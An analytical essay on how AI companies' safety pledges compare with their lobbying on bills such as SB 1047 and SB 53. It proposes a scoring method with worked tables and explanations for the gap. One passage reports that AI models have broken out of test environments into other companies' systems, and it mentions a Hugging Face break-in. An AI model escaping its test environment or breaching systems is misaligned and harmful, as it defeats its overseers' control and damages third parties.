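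A spokesperson first defended the draft by saying it represented the proposals in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, which the company had been promoting since June. Within days Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, published a longer defence. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces it with objections. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what the framework would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the text with a few of them. The draft did not contain everything the company wanted, partly because Amodei's newer ideas about slowing the pace of AI were not yet ready to be written as policy.

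Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, accepted that a company doesn't circulate its ideal law, but he still thought it a bad sign that Anthropic was willing to offer this one as a starting point. His argument is the stronger one, because legislators tend to bargain down from an industry's opening offer, especially when it comes from the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

### Which state laws would survive

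Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. He said any override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and he wanted common federal rules for disclosing tests and reporting incidents. States would keep their laws on child protection and whistleblowers, and their courts could still hold companies liable under common law. Any ambiguity in the text would favour the states. He added that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a law that did not constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level, and that Anthropic had to address such concerns to move the debate forward.

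That is a fair description of the politics, but it doesn't settle whether the trade was a good one. Disclosure and incident reporting are the core of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. Replacing those requirements with federal rules would be consistent with that endorsement if the federal rules were at least as strong. Mowshowitz said the draft was nothing like a very strong standard.

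Cimino wrote that Anthropic would revise the text to make clearer that states have an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model. The leaked version therefore left both roles unclear. Independent evaluation is the subject of the Massachusetts proposal, and Anthropic had publicly endorsed the Illinois audit law months earlier. Read broadly, the federal draft could have overridden the kind of state law the company was supporting elsewhere.

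If so, bad drafting seems more likely than a plan to undo the Illinois law, because Anthropic would have gained little by endorsing a law it meant to kill. But lobbying has to be scored on the text that lawmakers received. If a legislator had copied the clause into law, its effect would have been the same whatever Anthropic intended.

### When the government could stop a model

Critics were also angry about the conditions for blocking a model. Cimino said the Commerce Department should be able to ask a federal court to block a model quickly in an emergency, as regulators can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He thought such a large power needed safeguards against abuse, though he accepted the bar must not be so high that the power was never used.

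Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because mistakes with frontier AI can be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. He thought it could already do this in practice by improvising, as it did with Anthropic's model Fable 5 earlier in 2026. Hashim's charge that the draft would make dangerous models legally harder to stop depends on whether the draft would displace those improvised powers. Cimino said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers alone. If the text does that, Hashim's charge is much weaker at the federal level, though it could still hold for the states.

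Because Anthropic had had a model taken off the market, it knew how disruptive an improvised order could be, and it had a strong commercial reason to want a high legal bar. Either motive would produce the same clause, so its text doesn't show which mattered more.

Cimino said the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion came straight from California law. The numbers do match, but that law, SB 53, uses them to help define the risks that companies must plan for and disclose. Under Anthropic's draft, the government may act only if a danger meets the threshold and is also imminent. A threshold that is reasonable for planning can be far too high for stopping a model. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, would presumably have fallen well short of the one in Anthropic's draft. Cimino conceded that it was probably time to look at the thresholds again.

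Mowshowitz objected that the lab would choose the evaluator, who would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. This is a real conflict of interest, but it is weaker evidence that a company is not serious about safety than it first seems, because the Massachusetts proposal also has developers hire their own evaluators, and that bill went beyond what Google and OpenAI would accept.

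The public record is also biased toward companies whose lobbying stays private. Before the leak, anyone scoring Anthropic on preemption would have relied on its June statement to Congress and given it a good score. Other companies surely send draft text to lawmakers too, and most of it never leaks. Anthropic's score would fall because its draft became public, while a company that had privately sent Congress a worse draft would keep its score.

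### Amodei's answer

Amodei took up the criticism himself. In his essay at the end of November he set out five elements that he thinks frontier AI legislation should contain:

- risk assessments by developers
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors
- rules to pace the development of frontier AI

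The October draft had some of this, in its periodic evaluations, but nothing to slow development down.

In early December, Amodei replied on X to a critic who doubted that Anthropic would back such laws. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes a translation of the post. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would support all five elements, and that federal preemption should serve mainly as a floor, which lets states pass stricter laws. He admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the October document as a complete bill, and that its preemption clause was too broad. He denied that the company had given up on strict regulation. He said Anthropic had always pushed for the toughest rules that could realistically pass, including during the fights over SB 1047 and SB 53, and that both opponents of regulation and safety advocates had criticized it for doing so.

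The reply goes further than Cimino's defence seven weeks earlier. Cimino had wanted common federal rules on disclosure and incident reporting to replace state ones. Under a federal floor, California could keep its own rules on both and make them stricter. The reply also goes further than Amodei's position in June 2025, when he thought a federal transparency standard could supersede state laws.

Most AI pledges concern what a company will do with its models, but this one concerns what it will lobby for. An observer can check it against each bill without arguing over how closely the bill matches a promise about testing. Amodei expects the coming months to be busy for AI legislation and says he will be closely involved at the state and federal levels.

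He left exceptions for cases where Anthropic might disagree with its critics about how to put the five elements into practice or about a measure's political prospects. The second exception is wide, because a company can cite political realism to justify asking for a weaker version of almost any strong bill. Political realism was also Cimino's reason for putting preemption in the October draft.

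## Building a comparable score for AI companies

Amodei's promise about which laws Anthropic will support is unusually easy to check because it is a promise about lobbying. Checking most other pledges requires collecting the company's positions on bills, judging them by a standard and comparing the result with the pledge. Nobody does all of this for AI, but two published assessments each do part of it.

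### Scoring the promises

Wang and colleagues score companies on the pledges, using 30 yes-or-no indicators excerpted word for word from the White House commitments, so it is hard for a company to object that the scorers invented the standard. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation each time, and the whole team settled disagreements. They used only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

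The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 combinations, or 75.6%, which the paper calls substantial. About half of the final answers were "yes", so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The scorers got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Vague promises, such as one to empower "trust and safety teams", caused much of the disagreement. Still, the paper reports its agreement rate, which InfluenceMap has not done. Scoring AI lobbying on a five-point scale would probably produce lower agreement at first.

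Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52% in the published paper's abstract and 53.3% in a longer version, while the 16 scores they list average 52.5%.

The scores leave out lobbying and are generous in places. The researchers credited a company for any step that fitted a commitment, even if the company contradicted that step elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Four of the 30 indicators concern marking AI-made audio and images. The eight companies that make no audio or image models passed these automatically, which added 13 percentage points to each company's score.

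### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks at lobbying. Its summer edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, each choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

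One indicator, "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations", covers public statements, consultation responses, testimony, help with drafting laws, and membership of associations or coalitions that lobby on safety. This is nearly as broad as InfluenceMap's definition. The evidence for each company is a set of short entries, arranged by bill and mostly linked to sources.

The institute does not grade lobbying separately. Lobbying is one of ten indicators in the domain for information sharing and public messaging, along with others such as whether the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. If the experts weighted all ten equally, lobbying would make up one-sixtieth of a company's overall grade.

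| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D− |

(At one point the institute gives OpenAI a C+ overall. A C+ starts at 2.3, so the C is right.)

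OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a B− for information sharing, although the institute describes their stance on safety regulation as "more hostile" than Anthropic's. On the institute's grading scale, a B is for companies that publicly support most safety initiatives, and companies that discourage stronger oversight get a D or below. The other nine indicators must have raised both grades. OpenAI's grade therefore shows little about how it lobbies, and the entries behind the grade are much more informative.

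The index also reports that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. The reviewers saw the widest gap at Google, where DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has issued public warnings but the parent company is, in their words, "largely uncooperative on policy". They cited OpenAI's shifting positions on state bills and its connection to the super PAC Leading the Future. At xAI, they contrasted Musk's support for SB 1047 with the company's silence on almost everything else.

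This finding is the closest anyone has come to assessing the pledge-lobbying gap in AI, but it is an impression shared by some of the reviewers, not a score. It also combines different problems. Hassabis's interviews are not pledges, so the Google case is mostly about candour, and xAI's silence doesn't contradict anything Musk said. The institute's practical advice addresses the gap more directly, since it tells both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments.

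### Checking the entries

An assessment like this depends on accurate entries, and the one on OpenAI and SB 1047 is wrong about OpenAI's letter. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 table listed outside evaluations and incident reporting among OpenAI's targets, but the letter attacks neither. The institute repeated the claim almost word for word in 2026, citing a Bloomberg story.

Wiener overstated what OpenAI had conceded. According to Silicon Republic, he said the company had acknowledged that the bill was implementable, but OpenAI (2024) wrote only that it supported the intent behind some of the provisions.

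The institute's entries on SB 53 have a similar problem. Its reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing the bill, but the table they were given lists "No public stance". The evidence of OpenAI's position, its August 2025 letter to Newsom, is quoted in the same table under the wrong heading. In another entry, the institute treats Anthropic's preference for federal law, stated when it endorsed SB 53, as a departure from its earlier view, although Anthropic had said much the same to Newsom in August 2024.

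Press reports can be just as unreliable. A Reuters story carried by ThePrint, an Indian news site, attributes to Meta nearly the same remark about California's business climate that The Markup quotes from Google. An analyst who trusted the Reuters story would have little evidence to count against Google, which it says only "expressed concerns".

The institute also takes part in these debates. It supported SB 1047, and one of its ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own October 2025 statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence for now. It says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, yet one of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047. InfluenceMap and Ceres have commitments of their own, and nothing suggests that the institute made its mistakes deliberately. But readers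 will notice that its mistake about SB 1047 makes an opponent of the bill look worse. A new scorer would do better to take no position on the bills it codes.

### No IPCC for AI

The largest problem is the lack of a standard, which better checking would not solve. InfluenceMap can call a position unscientific because governments have agreed on a temperature goal and the IPCC reviews which pathways meet it. No treaty sets a tolerable level of risk from AI, and no measured quantity is equivalent to tonnes of carbon dioxide.

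The evidence on AI risk was also mostly about the future when these arguments began. In 2024 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 1047 as dealing with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Since then, models have broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems. These incidents make the danger harder to dismiss, but they don't show legislators how often a developer should test or who should check the results.

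Anthropic thought experts disagreed about SB 1047 partly because fast progress makes regulation urgent while leaving the methods for reducing risk unsettled. House Science Committee Democrats cited immature safety standards as a reason to oppose the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported the bill, and Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, opposed it. A company that lobbied against the bill had some serious experts on its side, which is rarely true of a company that lobbies against cutting emissions.

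### Three substitutes

The simplest substitute is to use each safety bill, as proposed, as the standard and score companies by how far they support it. A bill is specific and has a date, and anyone can read it. Wang and colleagues note that earlier researchers had scored AI companies against government texts, including the draft EU AI Act, though those researchers scored conduct rather than lobbying.

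But a bill can be badly written. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that an early version of SB 1047 still contained words in its definition of a covered model that the drafters had meant to remove. A mechanical scorer would have marked down a company that asked for the same deletion, because the request would have changed the original text. A bill can also reduce protection. The ten-year ban on state AI laws was a legislative proposal too, so a company that backed it would earn +2 by this method. InfluenceMap screens out such proposals by checking whether the government is still a party to the Paris Agreement, but there is no equivalent test for AI.

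Scoring a company against its own pledges avoids the argument about whose standard is right and exactly fits the definition of the pledge-lobbying gap. But it rewards companies for promising little, and it cannot score a company that made no pledge, such as Andreessen Horowitz.

Companies also change their pledges. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced some of its binding commitments with industry-wide recommendations that it does not commit to following alone. Under this benchmark, weakening or dropping a pledge would make a company's later lobbying look more consistent. The scorer should therefore use the pledge in force on the day of the lobbying and publish a separate list of every pledge a company has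 withdrawn.

The International AI Safety Report, one of two candidate expert reports, is the nearest thing to an IPCC assessment. An international panel chaired by Bengio has produced it since 2024, and governments from about 30 countries nominated advisers. It reviews evidence on capabilities and risks but deliberately makes no policy recommendations. It could help an analyst judge a company's claim that a risk is imaginary, but not the company's view of a 72-hour reporting deadline.

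The other is the report of a working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, Wiener's office said SB 53 enacts the group's recommendations by requiring the largest companies to disclose their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and by protecting whistleblowers. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic summed up the group's approach as "trust but verify". The recommendations are concrete enough to score companies against. They also have some claim to balance, because Li helped lead the group after opposing SB 1047. But one governor chose the group's members, for one state, and the recommendations will become outdated quickly.

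The pledges are the best main benchmark for measuring a gap, and the California recommendations are a useful second one, mainly for companies that have promised little. Scorers still need the bill to establish what the company was responding to.

### An illustration with five companies

SB 1047 shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. The codes below illustrate the arithmetic but are not ratings, because each company's code is based on one or two documents or on press quotations.

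The codes run from −2 to +2, as in InfluenceMap's scheme. A company gets +1 for supporting a bill in general terms. It gets −1 for opposing a bill that contains a promised or recommended duty, or −2 if it attacks the duty itself. When the benchmark is the bill as introduced, plain opposition gets −2.

OpenAI headed its letter "OPPOSE", so it gets −2 on the bill. It didn't attack any duty it had promised to take on, so it gets −1 on its pledges. Google gets the same scores. Meta attacked testing it had promised to do, according to the Washington Examiner's report on its letter, so it gets −2 on both. Anthropic gets −1 on the bill because its amendments would have removed much of the original text. But it gets +1 on its pledges because it wanted the law to require companies to publish protocols and be honest about them. Musk said California should "probably" pass the bill, so xAI gets +1 on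 both.

The California recommendations came after SB 1047, so they can only be applied to it in hindsight. OpenAI, Google and Meta each score −1 because they opposed the bill, which contained all three measures, though they didn't criticize any of the three in the passages quoted. Anthropic scores +1 because it accepted all three in principle, though it wanted a longer reporting deadline and narrower whistleblower protection.

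| Company | Bill as introduced | Own pledges | California recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Anthropic | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Google | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Meta | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| xAI | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The next step converts each code *s* to the 0 to 100 scale that InfluenceMap's cut-offs imply:

Lobbying score = 25 × (*s* + 2)

A code of −2 becomes 0, −1 becomes 25 and +1 becomes 75. The gap is the pledge score minus the lobbying score.

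The pledge score can be set in two ways. The first gives all five companies 100, because each had signed the Seoul commitments. The second uses the pledge-keeping scores from Wang and colleagues, which are 83.3 for OpenAI, 80.0 for Anthropic, 76.7 for Google and 66.7 for Meta. They did not score xAI, which never signed the White House commitments.

| Company | Gap, pledge score 100: bill | Pledges | California | Gap, pledge-keeping score: bill | Pledges | California |
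|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100 | 75 | 75 | 83 | 58 | 58 |
| Anthropic | 75 | 25 | 25 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| Google | 100 | 75 | 75 | 77 | 52 | 52 |
| Meta | 100 | 100 | 75 | 67 | 67 | 42 |
| xAI | 25 | 25 | 25 | – | – | – |

With the pledge score fixed at 100, Anthropic and xAI have smaller gaps than OpenAI, Google and Meta under all three benchmarks. The order within each group depends on the benchmark. Meta has the widest gap when measured against its own pledges and ties with OpenAI and Google under the other two benchmarks. Anthropic ties with xAI on two benchmarks and falls well behind it on the third.

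With the pledge-keeping scores, the ranking changes more. Meta has the widest gap of the four when measured against its pledges, but a narrower gap than Google or OpenAI on the other two benchmarks. Its lobbying is no better than theirs under any of them. Its gap shrinks because it kept fewer of its promises. Had OpenAI kept none of its promises, its gap measured against its pledges would be −25, and its lobbying would look better than its promises. Subtracting a lobbying score from a measure of conduct is therefore a mistake. The pledge score has to measure what a company promised, and whether it kept the promise belongs in a separate column.

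The version of the bill matters even more for Anthropic. Its August letter was mildly favourable to the amended text, which would score +1 and cut its gap on the first measure from 75 to 25. InfluenceMap's test of original intent supports using the earlier version, because Anthropic had helped to weaken the bill before favouring it. But Anthropic said openly what it wanted changed and why, and some of the changes were sensible. A score should not depend on which version is chosen, which is another reason to prefer the pledges as the benchmark.

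A single wrong entry can matter as much. If an analyst had relied on the institute's account of OpenAI's letter, the letter would have counted as an attack on outside evaluations and scored −2 against OpenAI's pledges. OpenAI's gap would have risen from 75 to 100, the same as Meta's.

### Rules for hard cases

Most lobbying is less clear than a letter headed "OPPOSE", so analysts need to settle their rules before they start coding. Otherwise they will tend to give the benefit of the doubt to companies they already like.

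Conditional support is the most common difficulty. Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support SB 1047 if lawmakers made all its amendments, and that it "may or may not" if they made only some. A workable rule is to score the bill as it would stand if lawmakers granted every condition. Anthropic scores well against its pledges under this rule because the duty to publish a protocol would have remained. The same rule gives −1 for the letter in which OpenAI (2025) asked California to accept the EU code or a federal agreement as compliance.

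Amendments that repair a bill should not count against a company. An amendment should count only if it removes a duty the company promised to accept or makes that duty harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic requested both kinds in its July letter. It asked lawmakers to fix wording that might have barred outsiders from testing a model until someone had already tested it, which is plainly a repair. It also asked them to expect less precise and repeatable test procedures, arguing that nobody can specify every test before a training run that lasts months. That may be true, but the change would have made the tests harder to check, so Anthropic should score −1 on that item.

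Its central proposal, to replace most enforcement before any harm with liability afterwards, is harder to score. One reader, in an online comment titled *What’s the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, found that passage "particularly concerning". Under the test, the proposal scores 0 against Anthropic's pledges, because none of them had accepted enforcement by the state, and −1 against the bill. Publishing the code given to each amendment would let readers who disagree with a code recalculate the total.

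Silence should get no code. A 0 means an unclear position and converts to 50, so coding silence as 0 would move every quiet company's score towards the middle. The institute's 2026 table lists no public stance for xAI on five laws or proposals and Musk's support on a sixth, SB 1047. xAI scores 54 if the silences are coded as 0 and 75, based on one post, if they are left out. Neither figure is worth publishing, so analysts should set a minimum amount of evidence, as InfluenceMap does, and give no score to companies that fall below it. They should also record where they looked, since "no public stance" can mean that they missed a letter.

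A preference for federal law should not by itself affect a company's score. OpenAI and Anthropic share that preference, but OpenAI gave it as a reason to oppose SB 1047, while Anthropic endorsed SB 53 anyway because progress in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The score should depend on what the company wants the state to do in the meantime. A company that asks a state to stand aside should get −1, or 0 if it backs a specific federal bill with the same duties. The three federal bills that OpenAI backed in its 2024 letter would not have met that test, as OpenAI described them.

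Letters from associations need a separate score, as in InfluenceMap's method. On 6 September 2024 a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, while agreeing that efforts to promote AI safety were "critical". The letter scores −2 because it asks for a veto, but it is less clear whose record the score belongs on. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, posted the letter on its website. The analyst should still check the list of signatures to confirm that the association signed it, and check that each company was a member at the time.

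The rule for counting trade groups' positions also has to apply to every company alike. The Future of Life Institute counts an AI Alliance letter on New York's RAISE Act against Meta, but its entry for Meta on SB 1047 omits the Alliance, which publicly opposed that bill too. It also counts TechNet's opposition to SB 53 against Google but lists no stance on the bill for Meta. The institute should first have checked TechNet's membership list for every company in the index.

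### What companies would have to publish

Much of the uncertainty in the example comes from missing documents. A good measure would need companies to publish:

- every letter, consultation response and piece of testimony on an AI bill, with the version of the bill it addresses
- any legislative text they give to lawmakers or their staff, after a short delay if necessary
- their trade associations, what they pay each one, any board seats, and any association position on AI they disagree with
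- federal and state lobbying spending on AI, by bill and by side
- the date and wording of every safety pledge, and of every change to one

Companies would resist the second item most. It would have made the leak of Anthropic's draft bill unnecessary. Lawmakers might object too, since they often ask for draft language in confidence. Delaying disclosure until the bill's first vote would protect most of that confidentiality, but it would come too late for critics who want to influence the text.

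The last item would require almost no resources. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about each commitment, for example six months after making it, and that governments word commitments precisely enough for the public to verify them. A promise to publish test results before each release could be checked against a bill line by line, but a promise to protect "children" is of little use as a benchmark, as Google's work on chatbot laws shows.

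Some of this could start without a new law. The institute already surveys companies, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai responded in 2026. The survey's 34 questions cover whistleblowing, outside testing, the use of models inside the company, and safety practices. Adding a section on lobbying would take little work, and a refusal to answer would at least be on the record. The companies would still be reporting on themselves, so the analysts would need the letters to check the answers.

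## Why companies pledge one thing and lobby for another

A gap score can show that a company lobbies against its own pledge, but not why. The remedy depends on the reason. A memo might close the gap if the lobbyists have never heard of the pledge, but not if the company made the pledge to prevent a law. Besides companies using trade associations to hide their lobbying from consumers, there are five main explanations, and they predict different behaviour.

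| Explanation | What the company should do if it is true |
|---|---|
| It pledged to forestall a law | Pledge when a law looks likely, cite the pledge as a reason not to legislate, and lose interest when the threat passes |
| Its departments do not coordinate | Fix the conflict soon after someone points it out |
| It can drop a pledge but not a law | Resist even a law that copies its pledge, and drop the pledge when it becomes costly |
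| It shares the aim but rejects the instrument | Propose another instrument that would bind it as tightly, and stop objecting if it gets one |
| It means the pledge and wants rivals bound too | Support the law |

GM's campaign against California's 2035 rule and OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 are good test cases because both companies lobbied under their own names and explained why.

### Pledging to keep a law away

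Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model pollution law as something consumers can get only by paying the cost of organising for it. The model has three steps:

1. Firms choose how far to cut pollution voluntarily.
2. Consumers compare what a law would add to those cuts with the cost of organising for one.
3. If a law would add enough, they organise and fight the firms over it. Otherwise they stay at home and the voluntary cuts stand.

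Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would be worth 30 to consumers and organising to get it would cost them 10. If firms do nothing, consumers organise and gain 20 after costs. If firms first make voluntary cuts worth 22 to consumers, a law would add only 8, which is less than the cost of organising, so consumers don't organise. They are better off by 2, and firms have cut less than the law would have required.

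Maxwell and colleagues found support for the model in data on toxic chemicals. Firms released less when membership of conservation groups grew, and the researchers took that growth as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely. The evidence isn't conclusive, because larger conservation groups can also organise larger boycotts. Innes and Sam (2008) list other possible motives for voluntary cuts, including avoiding boycotts, legal liability and inspections.

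Egorov and Harstad (2017) model boycotts in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*. When there is no regulator, being able to regulate itself hurts the firm, because it gives activists a reason to keep up a boycott in the hope that the firm gives in. When there is a regulator, the firm regulates itself to head off a law, and activists boycott to make a law more likely.

In both models, the firm actually restrains itself. A company that announces a target for 2040 has not yet done anything, so if people believe the pledge, it can weaken demand for a law much more cheaply.

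*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. In a summary published by Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra explains that firms may be trying to signal that they are solving the problem themselves, which makes costly regulation look unnecessary.

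The experiments measured how people responded to a programme, not whether legislatures passed fewer laws. The effect doesn't depend on the company's motive, so a sincere pledge could weaken support for a law as much as an insincere one.

GM's timing fits this explanation, since its pledge came a few months after California announced the 2035 ban. Its arguments fit less well, because GM complained about demand and cost and does not seem to have argued that its own pledge made the rule unnecessary. OpenAI came closer to that argument when it listed its White House commitments among the federal efforts already under way. Nearly all the leading American developers had joined those commitments, and broad participation was the feature that mattered most in the experiments.

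But AI pledges have also helped produce laws. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in 2023. They write that these frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Some people who promoted the frameworks never meant them to replace laws. One of them wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary adoption was no substitute for regulation. Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, also cited the companies' promises in arguing for the bill, so a pledge made to forestall a law can end up helping the law's sponsor.

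### Targets the lobbyists never heard of

Meager spoke to three former chief sustainability officers who had worked at large Californian technology companies. All three said that trade associations, especially the US Chamber of Commerce, regularly misrepresented their companies' views on climate, and that this could happen because a company communicated its net zero strategy poorly. Dominic Gogol of the We Mean Business Coalition, which promotes corporate climate action, told Meager that a board can approve a climate target without anyone telling the company's lobbying firms.

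*Corporate Political Responsibility* (2021), an interview from the University of Michigan's Erb Institute, describes government affairs staff and their colleagues as starting from different assumptions and priorities. Telling government affairs staff about a company's target might therefore not be enough to bring its lobbying into line. The business school HEC Paris lists siloed organisations, weak oversight and trade associations as possible causes of the gap between pledges and lobbying.

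This explanation probably fits some companies, but fewer than it first seems to. One of Meager's three sources described government affairs colleagues who knew about the conflict over climate and accepted it in return for the Chamber's help on tax and data privacy. Better communication would not have changed that decision. All three sources were anonymous and worked on the sustainability side, and the lobbyists might describe the conflict differently.

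A company that has published a review of its trade associations' climate positions can no longer claim not to know them. If it is still paying the same dues three years later, it has presumably accepted those positions in exchange for the other benefits of membership.

Poor internal coordination doesn't explain the gap at GM or OpenAI. GM reaffirmed its 2035 goal while thanking Congress for cancelling the waiver, and OpenAI's letter named its own pledges. The explanation fits Lowe's better, since the company wrote a great deal about net zero and did almost no climate lobbying itself, while its associations opposed climate policy. It also fits Meta better, at least at first. In June 2024, Meta told Wiener that benchmarks for safety testing didn't exist, a month after promising in Seoul to set risk thresholds. Whoever wrote the letter may not have read the promise. However, groups that Meta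 had helped to found were still fighting similar duties in New York a year later, when the conflict was hard to overlook.

At least one AI company's pledge has improved coordination. Holden Karnofsky led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes what it took to stop users from tricking models into helping with biological or chemical weapons. The work involved engineers, customers who wanted exemptions and partners who sell access to the models, all with other priorities. The policy gave them a common goal and an officer to coordinate the work. He thinks that without it, some teams would have made the effort and others wouldn't, and the protection would have been weak.

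The same officer checks major contracts for consistency with the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) doesn't list reviewing lobbying among the officer's duties, though the list is not exhaustive. Adding it would be an easy way for a company to rule out ignorance as the cause of any gap between its pledges and its lobbying.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can change a pledge whenever it likes, but it needs a legislature or a court to get rid of a law. It may therefore oppose a law that requires less than it has pledged.

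Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, matched each level of dangerous ability in its models with a set of safeguards. The company promised to pause development and release if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and moved some of the more demanding future ones into a list of recommendations for the industry.

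Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were inconclusive, partly because stronger models had come out by the time they finished. Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate", in which federal action on safety had made little progress. It doubted that one company alone could meet the highest requirements, such as a security standard against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND describes as "currently not possible".

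The policy also states that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

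Karnofsky's main argument, however, was that rigid commitments were harder to get right than he had expected, and that the old policy distorted the company's safety work. For example, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on what it had promised. Its policy had always let it loosen its safeguards in some circumstances, at first only in an "extreme emergency" and later if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without similar protections. But in the comments on Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz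 reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. The critics seem right in cases where employees described the conditional promise as unconditional.

Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, four of them after version 3.0. Not every change weakened it. Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents, so it can revise the voluntary policy without changing what SB 53 requires of it.

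Anthropic shows how easily a company can drop a pledge, but not that companies resist laws for this reason, since it endorsed both SB 53 and the Illinois audit law. (SB 53 doesn't require a pause, so endorsing it cost less than keeping the old promise would have.)

The explanation fits GM better. GM could postpone its 2035 "aspiration" without paying anyone, and Volvo, Volkswagen and others have dropped similar goals. Missing California's quota would have meant fines from model year 2026, and removing the rule took a vote in Congress. The explanation also fits OpenAI in 2024, because SB 1047 would have let a court treat the company's own safety protocol as evidence. But two years later OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which seems unlikely for a company that mainly wants to keep its options open.

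### Supporting the aim and rejecting the law

When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, tried to make companies disclose climate information, the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber quickly filed legal complaints against the rule. A Roundtable spokesperson told Meager that its members were "leading the way in transparent, voluntary climate-related disclosures", but that the rule was "counterproductive and beyond the SEC's statutory authority". A company can coherently hold both views, but it would say the same thing if it had disclosed voluntarily to avoid a rule.

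A company that sincerely objects to a bill should be able to name a law it would accept. Anthropic did this with SB 1047, when it proposed a different form of enforcement and cautiously favoured the bill after the legislature adopted some of Anthropic's changes. Karnofsky's complaints about Anthropic's own policy make such objections easier to believe, because a company that finds its own rules badly designed can honestly think the same of a legislator's.

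GM said it wanted a single national standard. That reason would be convincing if GM were willing to back one with the same end date as California's, but its industry's lobbying suggests it might not be. In 2025 the main carmakers' association asked the federal government for standards weaker than the existing ones. OpenAI's stated preference for federal rules raises similar doubts, since the federal bills it backed in 2024 did not, by its own description, require safety testing. By 2026 it was supporting state laws, so either its preference for Congress was never a firm principle or it had given up waiting.

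### Wanting competitors bound

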